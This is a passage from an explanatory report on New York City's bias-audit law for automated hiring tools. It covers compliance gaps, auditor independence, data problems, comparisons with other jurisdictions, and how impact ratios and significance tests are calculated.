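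It is tempting to conclude that about 95% of these employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues explain why that would be wrong. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one, because that depends on what software it uses and how much weight it gives to the output, and the employer alone knows both. They call this situation "null compliance". The term describes what the public can know, and should not be read as a polite word for cheating. They list seven possible reasons for finding nothing, and under the city's rule these have quite different legal consequences:

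| Why a search might find nothing | Is the employer in breach? |
|---|---|
| It does not use a covered tool | No |
| It uses one but has not heard of the law | Yes |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private | Yes, if it is using the tool |
| It sends notices by mail or email | No, but it must still post the audit summary |
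| It has posted the documents somewhere obscure | Possibly, since the rule requires a "clear and conspicuous" place |

The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. Because the replies were few and self-selected, they can't support an estimate for the whole sample. But they suggest that many employers had considered the law and decided they were exempt, rather than overlooked it.

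The sample leans towards professional jobs, and the search was done early. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that by some point in 2024, a public list of audits had reached only 25 companies, two of which had since taken their audits down. So the early timing of the search doesn't fully explain the small number of reports.

Of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that employers published, only nine were below 0.8. The tools may really have been that fair, but there is reason to doubt it. In a companion study, auditors told interviewers that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer with a bad result has a motive not to post it, because the city's fine is small next to the cost of a discrimination suit,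 and a published ratio of 0.6 would help the plaintiff. The figures from Wright and colleagues are what one would expect if employers held back bad results, though they don't prove that this happened.

### The claim that people make the decisions

Employers most often argue that their recruiters make the decisions and the software only helps. The rule gives this argument some support. *NYC AI Audit Law*, a September 2023 article by Fleischer-Black for the Cybersecurity Law Report, quotes the auditor Paul White as saying that several of his clients set their audits aside once the final rule made the requirement depend on how much weight the software's output carries. Jey Kumarasamy, a lawyer, thought many companies could reasonably say that their tools help them handle more applications without outweighing everything else. Recruiters do depart from the scores, for instance when the software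 returns only a few strong candidates, or when they chose the wrong keywords and the wrong people rank at the top.

Under the rule, some human involvement is not enough to exempt an employer. If a recruiter looks at every application but gives the tool's score more weight than anything else, the employer still needs an audit. A company that says it does "not solely" rely on its tool has ruled out only one of the three conditions. Critics sometimes make the exemption sound wider than it is, as the journalist Hilke Schellmann did when she told Columbia News Service that companies can escape the law by claiming some human involvement.

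The argument is weakest for the people at the bottom of the ranking. Suppose 600 people apply, the software ranks them, and a recruiter carefully reads the top 30 résumés. The employer can fairly say that a person decided on those 30, but nobody read the other 570 applications, and only the software's ranking excluded them. Kumarasamy himself acknowledged that recruiters often won't review all of the lowest-ranked applications. K.C. Halm, another lawyer in the article, thought that a tool that leaves only 30 résumés for people to review is arguably making a determination on its output alone, which would bring it within the law.

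The employer probably needs an audit. The department says that the law applies when a tool substantially helps to screen candidates "at any point" in the process, and the first cut is such a point. The employer could reply that the ranking only set the order in which the recruiter read, and that the recruiter stopped after finding enough good candidates, so nobody made any decision about the 570. That reply has some basis, because the rule defines screening as determining whether a candidate should advance.

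An employer could test its claim against its own records. The claim is credible if recruiters open nearly every application and regularly advance people with low scores, but not if they almost never open applications from the bottom half of the scores. Outsiders don't have these records, and survey estimates of how often software rejects people by itself vary too widely to show how many of the 23 employers were right.

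Even an honest employer may find it hard to tell whether the law covers its tool. Many tools include knockout questions, which eliminate applicants who lack a requirement such as a certificate. A single knockout question is hardly a prediction, but James Sherer, a lawyer who advises on the law, suggested that enough of them in a sufficiently sophisticated program could require an audit. Nobody knows how many that would take. One employer in the Cornell study responded to the uncertainty by publishing an audit with a long disclaimer saying the law did not cover the tool.

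An employer can also lawfully avoid the audit by no longer using the tool for New York jobs. A lawyer at Morrison & Foerster told Columbia News Service that some companies had given up AI tools entirely, and that some of his clients worried they would reach fewer diverse candidates as a result. The law requires employers to make the audit summary public, but Sherer had also come across the theory that they need only show the audit to applicants.

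Because the law's scope depends on how an employer uses a tool, a person can apply to two companies that use the same software and find an audit at only one. Wright and colleagues would prefer the law to cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, whatever the employer says about its use. That would settle most of these arguments and let outsiders treat a missing audit as a likely breach. It would also remove the present rule's incentive for employers to rely less on the software, though that incentive has little value if they can avoid the audit requirement without changing how they use it.

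### The city's rule in 2026

New York appears not to have amended the rule in June 2026, despite a report that it did. At the end of July 2026, the city's rules website still showed the 2023 version as the adopted text. In late August, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* also described only that version. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) set out the department's pending proposals for businesses, which included rules on hidden fees and customer-service chatbots but none on hiring tools.

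The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated tools affect the city's own employees, including how the city hires them, but does not change the duty to audit. A bill from May 2026 would create an office of AI oversight inside the department, but it was still in committee according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026).

Employers may still face closer attention under the old rule. DLA Piper expected more pressure on the department after the State Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective", according to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department's new commissioner, Samuel Levine, has an AI plan that emphasizes enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). WilmerHale advises companies to list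 the automated hiring tools they use, which is sensible because an employer's legal department can't decide whether a tool needs an audit without knowing the tool is in use.

### What other laws require

Outside New York City, the main laws on hiring tools rely on prohibitions, notices and documentation. Yearly independent audits with published results remain unusual.

| Law | Start date | Does it require a bias audit? |
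|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Enforced since July 2023 | Yes, every year, by an independent auditor |
| Illinois, HB 3773 | January 1, 2026 | No. It forbids discrimination and requires notice |
| California, Civil Rights Council regulations | October 1, 2025 | No, but they encourage testing |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Due January 1, 2027 | No. It requires notices and explanations |
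| European Union, AI Act | Due December 2, 2027, for hiring systems | No outside audit, but vendors must assess their own systems |

The Illinois Human Rights Act prohibits employers from using AI in recruitment or hiring if the effect is to discriminate against a protected group, and from using zip codes as a proxy for one. Employers must also give notice that they use AI for these purposes. Because the prohibition covers effects, an employer that has never measured them is taking a risk, but the Act does not require employers to measure them.

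California's regulations apply existing discrimination law to any computational process that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one, a much broader definition than New York's. If an applicant sues, evidence that the employer tested for bias, or the lack of it, is relevant to the case. A court can consider how good and how recent the testing was, what it found and what the employer did about it. An old audit that found a problem nobody fixed could therefore do the employer more harm than good. Employers must also keep the data from these systems for four years, which a later auditor can use.

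Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required employers to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and to assess the impact of their systems every year. The legislature postponed that law and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower one that doesn't require yearly impact assessments. Under the new law, employers will have to tell people when an automated system materially influences a decision about them, and give those they turn down an explanation and a chance to ask for human review.

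The EU's AI Act classifies software that filters or evaluates job applicants as high-risk. A vendor will have to examine its data for possible bias, document how the system works, design it so that people can oversee it, and carry out a "conformity assessment" before selling it. Vendors of hiring systems do this assessment themselves, so it is closer to the internal testing HireVue describes than to an independent audit. Employers will have to assign someone competent to oversee the system and tell applicants that it is in use. These duties were to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them by sixteen months.

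The start dates for Colorado and the EU have both moved before, so an employer should check them again before relying on them.

### The federal retreat and the states' response

No federal statute requires employers to audit hiring tools. Employers used to have a federal incentive to audit anyway, because a large disparity could lead to action by the EEOC. In April 2025, President Trump's executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and told agencies to give low priority to enforcing it. The EEOC then moved to close pending complaints based on disparate impact alone. The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion, which declared the Uniform Guidelines unconstitutional, continued this policy.

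None of this repealed the 1991 statute, so applicants can still sue. In 2024, Wright and colleagues thought a New York employer might hide unfavorable audit results for fear of both the EEOC and private lawyers. The EEOC is now much less of a threat, so employers might publish a little more freely, though they may also see less reason to look for disparities.

Some states have moved the other way. New York State added disparate impact to its Human Rights Law. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* describes a test much like the federal one, including the question of whether there was a less discriminatory alternative. New Jersey's civil rights agency adopted its own disparate impact rules in December 2025. In New York City, the state amendment partly makes up for Local Law 144's lack of a passing score. The city law lets an employer post an impact ratio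 of 0.6 and keep using the tool, but an applicant can sue under state law, cite that figure, and ask why the employer did not use a less discriminatory tool.

### One résumé scorer in four cities

Imagine a company that uses the same résumé scorer in its New York, Chicago, Los Angeles and Berlin offices. For each opening, the scorer ranks 500 applicants and a recruiter reads the top 50. In every city, women reach the top 50 at 0.74 times the rate of men.

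In New York, the company probably needs a yearly independent audit, since the ranking alone eliminates 450 people. It must post the 0.74 figure on its website and notify applicants who live in the city. Local Law 144 then lets the company keep using the tool, but state and federal law may not, unless the company can show that the scores are related to the job.

In Chicago, the company must give notice that it uses AI but doesn't have to audit the tool, so it may never find out about the 0.74 unless it chooses to check. If the disparity amounts to discrimination, the company is liable whether or not it knew.

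The law doesn't require an audit in Los Angeles either, but the company would be unwise to go without one. If a rejected woman sued, her lawyers could point to the lack of testing. They could also find the New York audit on the company's website and ask why nobody had checked the same software in California.

The AI Act's duties for hiring systems don't apply in Berlin until December 2027, but German law already prohibits indirect discrimination, which is roughly what Americans call disparate impact. EU data protection law also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. The company could therefore face legal trouble over the 450 unread applications well before the AI Act's duties apply. Once they do, the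 vendor must have completed its conformity assessment, and the company must oversee the system and inform applicants.

If the company tells its recruiters to read all 500 résumés and give the score no more weight than experience or education, it no longer has to audit the tool in New York, and its data protection problem in Berlin shrinks. Little changes in Chicago or Los Angeles, where the law also covers software that only helps people decide. If the recruiters still mostly follow the ranking, women may do no better than before, and the company in New York will no longer have to publish the figure that would show this.

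A careful company might decide to audit the scorer in all four cities anyway. New York's calculations are a reasonable starting point, but the company would have to add age and disability, which discrimination law protects in all four places. It would also need data from each office, because a tool can treat applicants evenly in one city and unevenly in another. In Berlin, the hardest part would be ethnicity, because employers there don't normally collect data in the American categories that New York's audit uses.

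## Choosing an auditor and assembling the data

An employer that needs an audit can find an auditor fairly easily in New York City, because almost anyone without ties to the tool can do the job. Supplying the data is harder, because the vendor often holds the scores, the employer may hold the applicants' answers about race and sex, and many applicants never answered those questions.

### Who counts as independent

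New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor", but the city defined independence only later, in its rule. A commenter on the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's website pointed out that the first draft of the rule, from September 2022, seemed to let employers audit themselves as long as the people doing the audit did not use the tool. The department tightened the definition that December.

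The final version is still quite permissive. It permanently bars people who worked on or with the tool from auditing it, but bars people with job or financial ties to the employer or vendor only if they have those ties during the audit. A data scientist could leave a vendor in May and audit one of its tools in June if they had never worked on that tool and could still judge it impartially. Auditors don't need the city's approval, and the department keeps no list of approved ones.

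Auditors' backgrounds vary widely. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 people working under the law, including auditors, consultants and lawyers, between July 2023 and January 2024. Some auditors were trained in social statistics or software engineering, others in human resources or occupational psychology. One firm modelled its work on an international standard that accountants use.

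The city also leaves auditors to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by practising auditors, bases its criteria on the text of the law and the auditors' own experience. Every auditor has to calculate the same ratios, but only some also examine how the company manages the risks of its tool.

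### Who pays, and for what else

The employer or the vendor normally hires and pays the auditor. The ban on auditors having a financial interest can't cover the audit fee, or no firm could charge for an audit. The rule doesn't mention other services the auditor might sell to the same client, which can earn it more than the audit does.

Groves and colleagues interviewed people who prepared companies for audits, carried out audits, advised on how to fix problems, or certified that someone else had done an audit properly. Many did more than one of these jobs, and many had audited companies that were already their clients. Two said that consulting on responsible AI paid better than the audit, which a client needs only once a year. This gives auditors another reason to go easy on clients.

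Financial auditing has stricter rules. Two interviewees noted that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after a series of accounting scandals, bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. One auditor, however, told the researchers that working closely with clients had improved the clients' record-keeping and made a better audit possible. Good audits do need good records, but an employer could hire one firm to organize its data and another to audit the tool. An auditor who advises on changes to the tool may count as having helped develop it, which would disqualify that auditor the following year, though the rule isn't explicit about this.

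Some employers had staff from another department do early audits, reasoning that they were independent enough. The final rule appears to forbid this, because those staff work for the employer.

Groves and colleagues want standards for auditors and an oversight body similar to the one for auditors of American public companies. Their interviews show which arrangements exist but not how common they are. They sent 42 invitations, and some auditors with published audits declined to take part.

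### What the auditor gets to see

Local Law 144 places every duty on the employer, but the vendor often has the data, and the law doesn't require vendors to share it. One auditor called vendor cooperation "one of the biggest obstacles" to complying with the law and said they had to be fairly aggressive to get the data. Others ran into non-disclosure agreements between the vendor and the employer. Vendors that cooperated often gave auditors a limited view of a database or a restricted connection to the software.

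Employers could also be reluctant to share data. One auditor said that some clients were "frugal" with their data at first and gave full access only after early results suggested a problem. This makes good results less reliable than bad ones, because if the early results had looked fine, the auditor might have finished the audit on partial data.

For a Local Law 144 audit, an auditor needs at least a table with one row per applicant, showing the tool's score or decision and the applicant's sex and race or ethnicity. That is enough to calculate every required ratio. But an auditor who has only the table can't tell why one group scored lower, and can't easily tell whether someone has left rows out. Another auditor acknowledged that a firm acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

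Even accurate totals can be too coarse to show disparities at particular stages of hiring. In Barcelona's job-matching service, women made up 51.5% of registrants and 49.8% of hires, which looks even. But using records from the stages in between, Galdón-Clavell found an impact ratio of 0.786 between the sexes in shortlisting for mid-salary jobs.

An auditor who can run the tool as well as see its scores can submit the same application twice with one detail changed, leave out an answer to see how the software handles the gap, or check whether an update has altered the scores. The pymetrics auditors had the company's code, so they could check whether filling in missing data had distorted the bias test. They could not have tested for this with only a table of final scores, even if they had suspected a problem.

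A thorough audit needs records of real applicants as well as the ability to run the tool, because an experiment with invented applicants can't show what happened to the real ones. Vendors worry that wider access would expose trade secrets. As a compromise, Gerchick and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any test they like through a remote connection without seeing the model's internal parameters. Most of the audits the researchers read did not state what access the auditor had, so a reader can't tell whether the auditor examined the tool closely or only did a calculation on a spreadsheet that the vendor prepared.

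### When no single company has everything

Pymetrics built its own models and held most of the relevant data, which gave Wilson and his colleagues an advantage that many auditors lack. Many hiring tools instead combine products from several companies. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) reviews the research and regulations on such tools and finds that knowledge about them is scattered.

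Imagine that applicants apply through a job board. A parser turns each résumé into fields, such as job titles and dates. A vendor's ranking software then scores these fields with a language model that the vendor rents from another company, and the employer interviews the top 30. An auditor might need something from each of them:

| Company | What it can provide | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
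| Job board | The original applications | How the other companies scored them |
| Ranking vendor | The scores and how it calculates them | Applicants' race and sex, and whom the employer interviewed |
| Model supplier | How it trained the language model | How the vendor uses the model to rank people |
| Employer | The cut-off, the interviews and the hires | How the software works inside |

Sharma and Molamohammadi note that job platforms such as LinkedIn and Indeed can hold applicant data that an employer needs for its audit, and that these platforms have no obligation to share it. Vendors can refuse to take part by citing trade secrets.

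Testing each product separately may miss bias that arises when they are used together. Suppose the parser accurately leaves a blank for each career break, for both men and women. The ranking software treats men and women equally when their records are complete, but it treats a blank as missing experience. Each product could pass its own test, but together they would rank people who had taken career breaks lower, and more of those people are women. An auditor would find the problem only by running the two products together or examining their combined results, and would then have to work out which company should fix it.

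Updates also make the records harder to audit. If the vendor changes its model in March and the employer raises its cut-off in June, a year's records cover three versions of the process. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend that companies record the software version and cut-off used for every decision. An auditor can't easily reconstruct this later, because vendors may not keep their old models.

The strongest claim in Sharma and Molamohammadi's paper is that no single company can see enough to audit the whole system, even when all of them cooperate. This is probably true of each company by itself, but cooperating companies could let an outside auditor test the whole chain, and the paper recommends such audits. The main obstacles are therefore cost and unwillingness. The paper draws on earlier research and legal texts and does not test any hiring system, so it cannot show how often products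 that pass separate audits discriminate when used together.

Employers have the most reason to push for better access, since they are legally responsible for their hiring decisions. Yet many rely on a vendor's report that the tool passed, according to *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026). Vendors may be liable too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit over Workday's screening software, the judge has ruled that a vendor can count as an employer under federal discrimination law if it does screening that its clients would otherwise do.

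An employer has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract, when it can ask for applicant-level scores, notice of updates and the right to have an auditor test the software. The vendor's records can be very useful. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, a Stanford study, used records from pymetrics and covered far more jobs than a typical employer could study with its own.

### The audits that employers published

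The best evidence of what auditors do comes from Gerchick and colleagues, who collected every Local Law 144 audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They spent hundreds of hours searching the websites of employers, vendors and auditors, copied the audit results into one dataset, and checked each entry against the original document. When a published selection rate did not match the numbers beside it, they recorded it as published and noted the discrepancy.

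They found 44 reports from 31 organizations, covering 116 audits. They count as one report what one organization published in one year about one vendor's tools, as examined by one auditor. An audit covers a single tool and job, so one report can contain several. Eleven auditors did all the work they could attribute, and three of them produced over half of the reports: Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group with 20% each, and BABL AI with 16%. Much of what the public knows about these tools therefore depends on how a few firms work.

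The collection contains only audits that organizations chose to publish and the researchers found, so it may leave out those with the worst results or data.

### Historical, pooled and test data

The city's rule normally requires an audit to use historical data, meaning data from real use of the tool on applicants or on employees seeking promotion. Any other data is test data, whether it comes from volunteers who took the assessment or from invented applicants. Several employers can pool their historical data.

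| Type of data | When an employer may rely on it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Its own historical data | When it has enough for a statistically significant audit | Small groups may have very few applicants |
| Pooled historical data | If it contributed its own data or has never used the tool | Other employers' applicants may dominate the results |
| Test data | If there are too few historical data for a statistically significant audit | The people tested may not resemble its applicants |

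In one of the rule's examples, an employer that has used a tool for three years and has plenty of data can use its own data or add them to a pool, but can't use test data. An employment agency with only six months of data can choose between a pool and test data. The department has not defined "statistically significant" and leaves the judgment to the auditor. It also lets employers limit the data to a period or region, as long as they explain why.

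Of the 44 reports, 75% used historical data and 16% used test data. Gerchick and colleagues could not tell which type the other 9% used.

Test data can be useful, as when pymetrics kept a large set of volunteers that let it test a model before any applicant used it. But the city sets no requirements for test data, and some auditors took full advantage of this by using random numbers from a standard Python function as the applicants' scores. If the auditor draws everyone's score from the same range, about half of each large group will score above the median, and the impact ratios will be close to 1 whatever the real tool does. A small group might still get a low ratio by chance, which also has nothing to do with the tool. In another case, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

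A new audit that uses real data can still rely on old data. The researchers found 2024 successors for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, nearly all by the same auditor as before. Some of these successors appeared to use data from the same period as the previous year's audit.

When employers pool their data, an audit may include little or no data from the employer that publishes it. An employer using a tool for the first time can rely on a pool that contains none of its own applicants. An employer that has already used the tool has to contribute data, but there is no minimum share. If it adds 500 applicants to a pool of 49,500, they make up 1% of the data, and a serious disparity among them would barely change the result. The other employers may also have used the tool for different jobs and with different cut-offs.

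Readers of an audit report usually can't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted it. Gerchick and colleagues found identical figures in different employers' reports, which they call silent duplicates. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted reports by DCI on HireVue tools that seemed to include results from the same analyses. This is lawful if the employers met the conditions for pooling data, but an applicant to JetBlue could easily mistake the figures for JetBlue's own.

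Pooling is still useful because it gives small employers enough data to study small groups. An auditor could publish the pooled result alongside the employer's own and state how many applicants each covers. Readers could then decide how much weight to give the pooled result.

### When applicants' race or sex is unknown

An auditor can compare groups of applicants only if someone has recorded which group each applicant belongs to. Of the 116 audits, 83% lacked data on race or sex for some of the applicants the tool had assessed. In several audits, applicants whose group was unknown far outnumbered those whose group was known.

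New York requires auditors to state how many people they left out for this reason, but not to consider how those people might change the result. Gerchick and colleagues worked this out with a simple calculation. They took one group at a time and supposed that every unknown applicant belonged to it. The group's selection rate is lowest if the tool rejected all of those applicants and highest if it advanced them all. With *x* unknown applicants, the rate must lie between these limits:

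- lowest rate = known selected / (known applicants + *x*)
- highest rate = (known selected + *x*) / (known applicants + *x*)

They then divided both limits by the rate of the most selected group, which they held fixed.

Suppose the tool advanced 50% of the applicants in group A and 45% of those in group B (90 of 200). The published impact ratio for B is 0.90, but the tool also assessed 100 people whose group is unknown.

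| Assumption about the 100 unknown applicants | Group B's selection rate | Group B's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor leaves them out | 90/200 = 0.45 | 0.90 |
| All belong to B, and none advanced | 90/300 = 0.30 | 0.60 |
| All belong to B, and all advanced | 190/300 = 0.63 | 1.27 |

The published impact ratio of 0.90 passes the four-fifths rule, but the true ratio could be as low as 0.60. At the other extreme, B would have the higher selection rate, and A's impact ratio would be 0.50 divided by 0.63, or 0.79. The audit is therefore compatible with adverse impact on either group. The range could be even wider, because some of the unknown applicants could belong to A and change its rate too. If A also had 200 known applicants, B's ratio could be anywhere from 0.59 to 1.41.

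Missing demographic data affects small groups most. In the rule's example of a "culture fit" test, eight applicants are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, and five of them score above the median. The published impact ratio for the group is 0.97. Another 15 applicants are of unknown sex or ethnicity. If all 15 belonged to this group, its ratio would be about 0.34 if none of them scored above the median and about 1.35 if all of them did.

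When Gerchick and colleagues applied the method to the published audits, 70% of the lower limits fell below 0.8. They also tried a milder assumption, that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones. If A and B each had 200 known applicants, 50 of the 100 unknown applicants would belong to B, and B's ratio would be between 0.72 and 1.12. Under this assumption, 28% of the lower limits in the published audits fell below 0.8.

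Neither assumption is realistic. The researchers acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group, and earlier work suggested to them that the mix is also unlikely to match that of the known applicants. The second assumption is more plausible, because some people in every group leave the question blank. So 28% is the better estimate of the share of results in doubt, though it could be too low if some groups are much less willing to answer than others.

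Even the 28% isn't an estimate of how many results would really fail the four-fifths rule. It includes ratios that were already below 0.8 as published, and it assumes that the tool rejected every unknown applicant in the group, which would be very unusual.

Auditors could often narrow the range with the tool's records, which they already have and which show whether an applicant advanced even if the applicant's race is unknown. If 45 of the 100 unknown applicants advanced and all 100 belonged to B, B's rate would be 135/300, or 0.45, and its ratio would still be 0.90. If only 20 had advanced, the ratio would be 0.73. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish the selection rate of unknown applicants along with limits like these. New York requires neither. Readers could not tell from the rate how the unknown applicants divide between the groups, but they could see whether the tool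 had selected them much more or less often than everyone else.

One recent experiment might seem to suggest that missing data matter less. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) hid race and sex labels in US census data and checked whether an audit would then recommend a different method of reducing bias. The recommendation changed in 37.3% of comparisons, but it changed in 53.8% when Tomar kept all the labels and reran the audit with a different random seed, which also changed the sample of people.

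This is a reason not to blame every unstable result on missing labels. It gives a New York auditor little reassurance, though, because Tomar hid the labels only from the methods for reducing bias and used the true ones to measure the disparities. The auditor has no true labels for the missing applicants, so the measurement itself is uncertain.

### Asking applicants or guessing

The most direct way to learn applicants' race and sex is to ask on a voluntary form and keep the answers away from recruiters. Some applicants will decline, perhaps because they fear the employer will use the answers against them, and they may differ from those who answer. The employer also has to link each answer to the tool's score for that applicant. Groves and colleagues note that federal regulations require employers to keep anonymized demographic records of their hiring, but an auditor can't calculate selection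 rates from these records unless someone can match them to the tool's decisions.

A hiring tool can put women at a disadvantage even if the employer doesn't record applicants' gender, but the employer can't measure the disadvantage without that data. One auditor described clients who did not collect ethnicity or gender because the information was sensitive, and then wrongly claimed that their tool could not be biased without it.

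The city's rules may even encourage employers not to ask applicants for demographic data. The department's guidance allows an employer that collects none to use test data, and the city sets no standards for that data. An employer that asks and gets enough answers has to use data from its real applicants and publish whatever the audit finds.

Auditors can also use software to guess applicants' sex, race or ethnicity from their names, and then calculate the ratios as usual. New York forbids this in bias audits, but auditors told Groves and colleagues that it still happens. One client with no data on gender had assumed that half its applicants were men and half were women, as in the national population. That assumption can't show whether the tool favored either sex, because it doesn't identify which applicants were men and which were women.

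Guessing from names is less crude but can make a disparity look smaller than it is. Suppose two groups are the same size, and the tool advances 50% of one and 40% of the other, so the true impact ratio is 0.80. If the software assigns a random fifth of each group to the other, the apparent rates become 48% and 42%, and the ratio rises to 0.875. Non-random mistakes could push the ratio in either direction. Names are also a poor guide to race for many Americans, especially in a city as diverse as New York.

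The ban therefore makes sense for the published figures. But an employer with no better data could use estimates from names privately, as a rough check on whether to investigate further. A good result would not prove that the tool is fair, because random errors in the estimates tend to make groups look more alike than they are.

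## Calculating differences in selection between groups

An auditor with a table of scores and demographic categories can calculate all the figures Local Law 144 requires in an afternoon, because the arithmetic is only division. It is harder to decide where to put the cut-off, which jobs to combine and which groups to compare. Two competent auditors can make these decisions differently and, from the same data, get one impact ratio above the four-fifths threshold and another well below it.

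### The city's two formulas

New York treats tools that select people differently from tools that only score them. If the tool itself advances applicants or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates a selection rate for each group:

- selection rate = applicants in the group whom the tool advanced / all applicants in the group

Other tools return a score and leave the employer to decide who advances. For these, as Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* explains, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates how many people in each group exceed it:

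- scoring rate = applicants in the group who scored above the median / all applicants in the group

In both cases, the impact ratio is a group's rate divided by the highest rate of any group. Suppose 120 men and 80 women take a test, and 66 of the men and 34 of the women score above the median. Their scoring rates are 0.55 and 0.425, so the impact ratio for women is 0.77.

The median works badly as a cutoff when scores are coarse. If a tool awards one to five stars and the median applicant gets four, only the five-star applicants count as above the median, even if the employer would interview anyone with four.

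Because the auditor needs a ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two, one audit can contain 23 ratios. In its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), the city's enforcement department takes these categories from a report that larger employers file with the EEOC. In July 2026 the EEOC's commissioners voted two to one to propose abolishing that report, according to the law firm Seyfarth. The report remains mandatory until they issue a final rule. If they do, New York's categories will refer to a discontinued federal report.

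The auditor also has to check whether being selected helps or hurts the applicant. Gerchick and colleagues found audits of a HackerRank plagiarism detection tool, where being "selected" means being flagged for suspected plagiarism. If such a tool flags 2% of one group and 1% of another, the formula gives the second group an impact ratio of 0.5, which makes that group look disadvantaged even though it is flagged half as often.

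### Where the cut-off falls

The city sets the cut-off for scoring tools at the median score, which Gerchick and colleagues call unrealistic because employers set their own thresholds. A company with 500 applicants and ten interview slots, for example, would interview only the top 2%.

Suppose two groups of equal size have scores that follow the same bell curve, except that group B's average is 0.2 standard deviations below group A's. That is a small gap, and the average member of B still outscores about 42% of A. The impact ratio nevertheless depends heavily on how many people the employer advances:

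| Share of all applicants advanced | Group A's rate | Group B's rate | Impact ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91.7% | 88.3% | 0.96 |
| 50% (the median) | 54.0% | 46.0% | 0.85 |
| 30% | 33.5% | 26.5% | 0.79 |
| 10% | 11.7% | 8.3% | 0.70 |
| 1% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.59 |

The tool and the applicants are the same in every row. The ratio falls as the cutoff rises because few people score near the top of the range, so a slight shift of the curve removes a larger proportion of them. If the employer advances the top half of applicants, the tool fails the four-fifths rule when the groups' average scores are more than about 0.28 standard deviations apart. If the employer advances only the top 10%, a gap of about 0.13 is enough.

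A tool can even get a perfect result at the median and a poor one among the top scorers. Suppose the two groups have the same average, but B's scores vary less, with a standard deviation of 0.8 against 1 for A. Half of each group scores above the median, so the city's formula gives a ratio of 1.0. If the formula instead counts who scores in the top 10%, the ratio is 0.60.

Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, point out that an employer could exploit this by choosing a cut-off at which the rates happen to be equal. The underlying ranking would still favor one group and could influence recruiters later in the process. Some employers have no cut-off. They interview down the list until somebody accepts an offer, or they treat the score as one consideration among several, so no single selection rate describes what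 the tool does. Newer tools that write a summary of each applicant don't produce a selection rate either.

An auditor can address most of these problems by calculating the ratio at many cut-offs, including the one the employer uses. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring disparities across the whole range of scores. The pymetrics auditors did this for one model in 2020, but New York requires the ratio only at the median score.

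### Differences that could be chance

An impact ratio shows how large a difference is, but not whether it could easily be due to chance. Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that each hire 30% of the men who apply and 20% of the women. Both have a ratio of 0.67, but one firm had 100 applicants of each sex and the other had ten. If the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the four-fifths rule would have indicated discrimination against men.

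Courts therefore look at significance tests as well. A common one divides the difference between two selection rates by the amount of random variation to expect in samples of that size:

z = (rate₁ − rate₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in the two groups, and p is the selection rate of both groups combined. If the tool treated the groups alike, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about one time in twenty. Statisticians conventionally call a result beyond those limits significant.

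| Advanced from group A | Advanced from group B | Impact ratio | Four-fifths rule | z | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.60 | Fails | 0.9 | No |
| 30 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.67 | Fails | 1.6 | No |
| 45 of 150 | 30 of 150 | 0.67 | Fails | 2.0 | Yes |
| 10,000 of 50,000 | 9,500 of 50,000 | 0.95 | Passes | 4.0 | Yes |

The rule and the test disagree in three of the four rows. In the first row, there is so little data that the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.2 and 1.9. In the last, it is almost certainly between 0.93 and 0.97, so the difference is real but small. An auditor who published these ranges would give readers more information than a pass or fail result does.

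Raghavan and Kim point out that the results of significance tests depend on the number of applicants. A small employer may discriminate badly but never have enough applicants for the test to detect it, while a very large employer will nearly always show a significant difference somewhere. Courts have no fixed formula and consider both the size of a difference and its statistical significance. New York's required calculations do not include a significance test.

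### Adding jobs together

Pooling is a tempting remedy for small numbers, but it can hide the very disparity the auditor is looking for. Suppose a vendor's tool screens applicants for two jobs:
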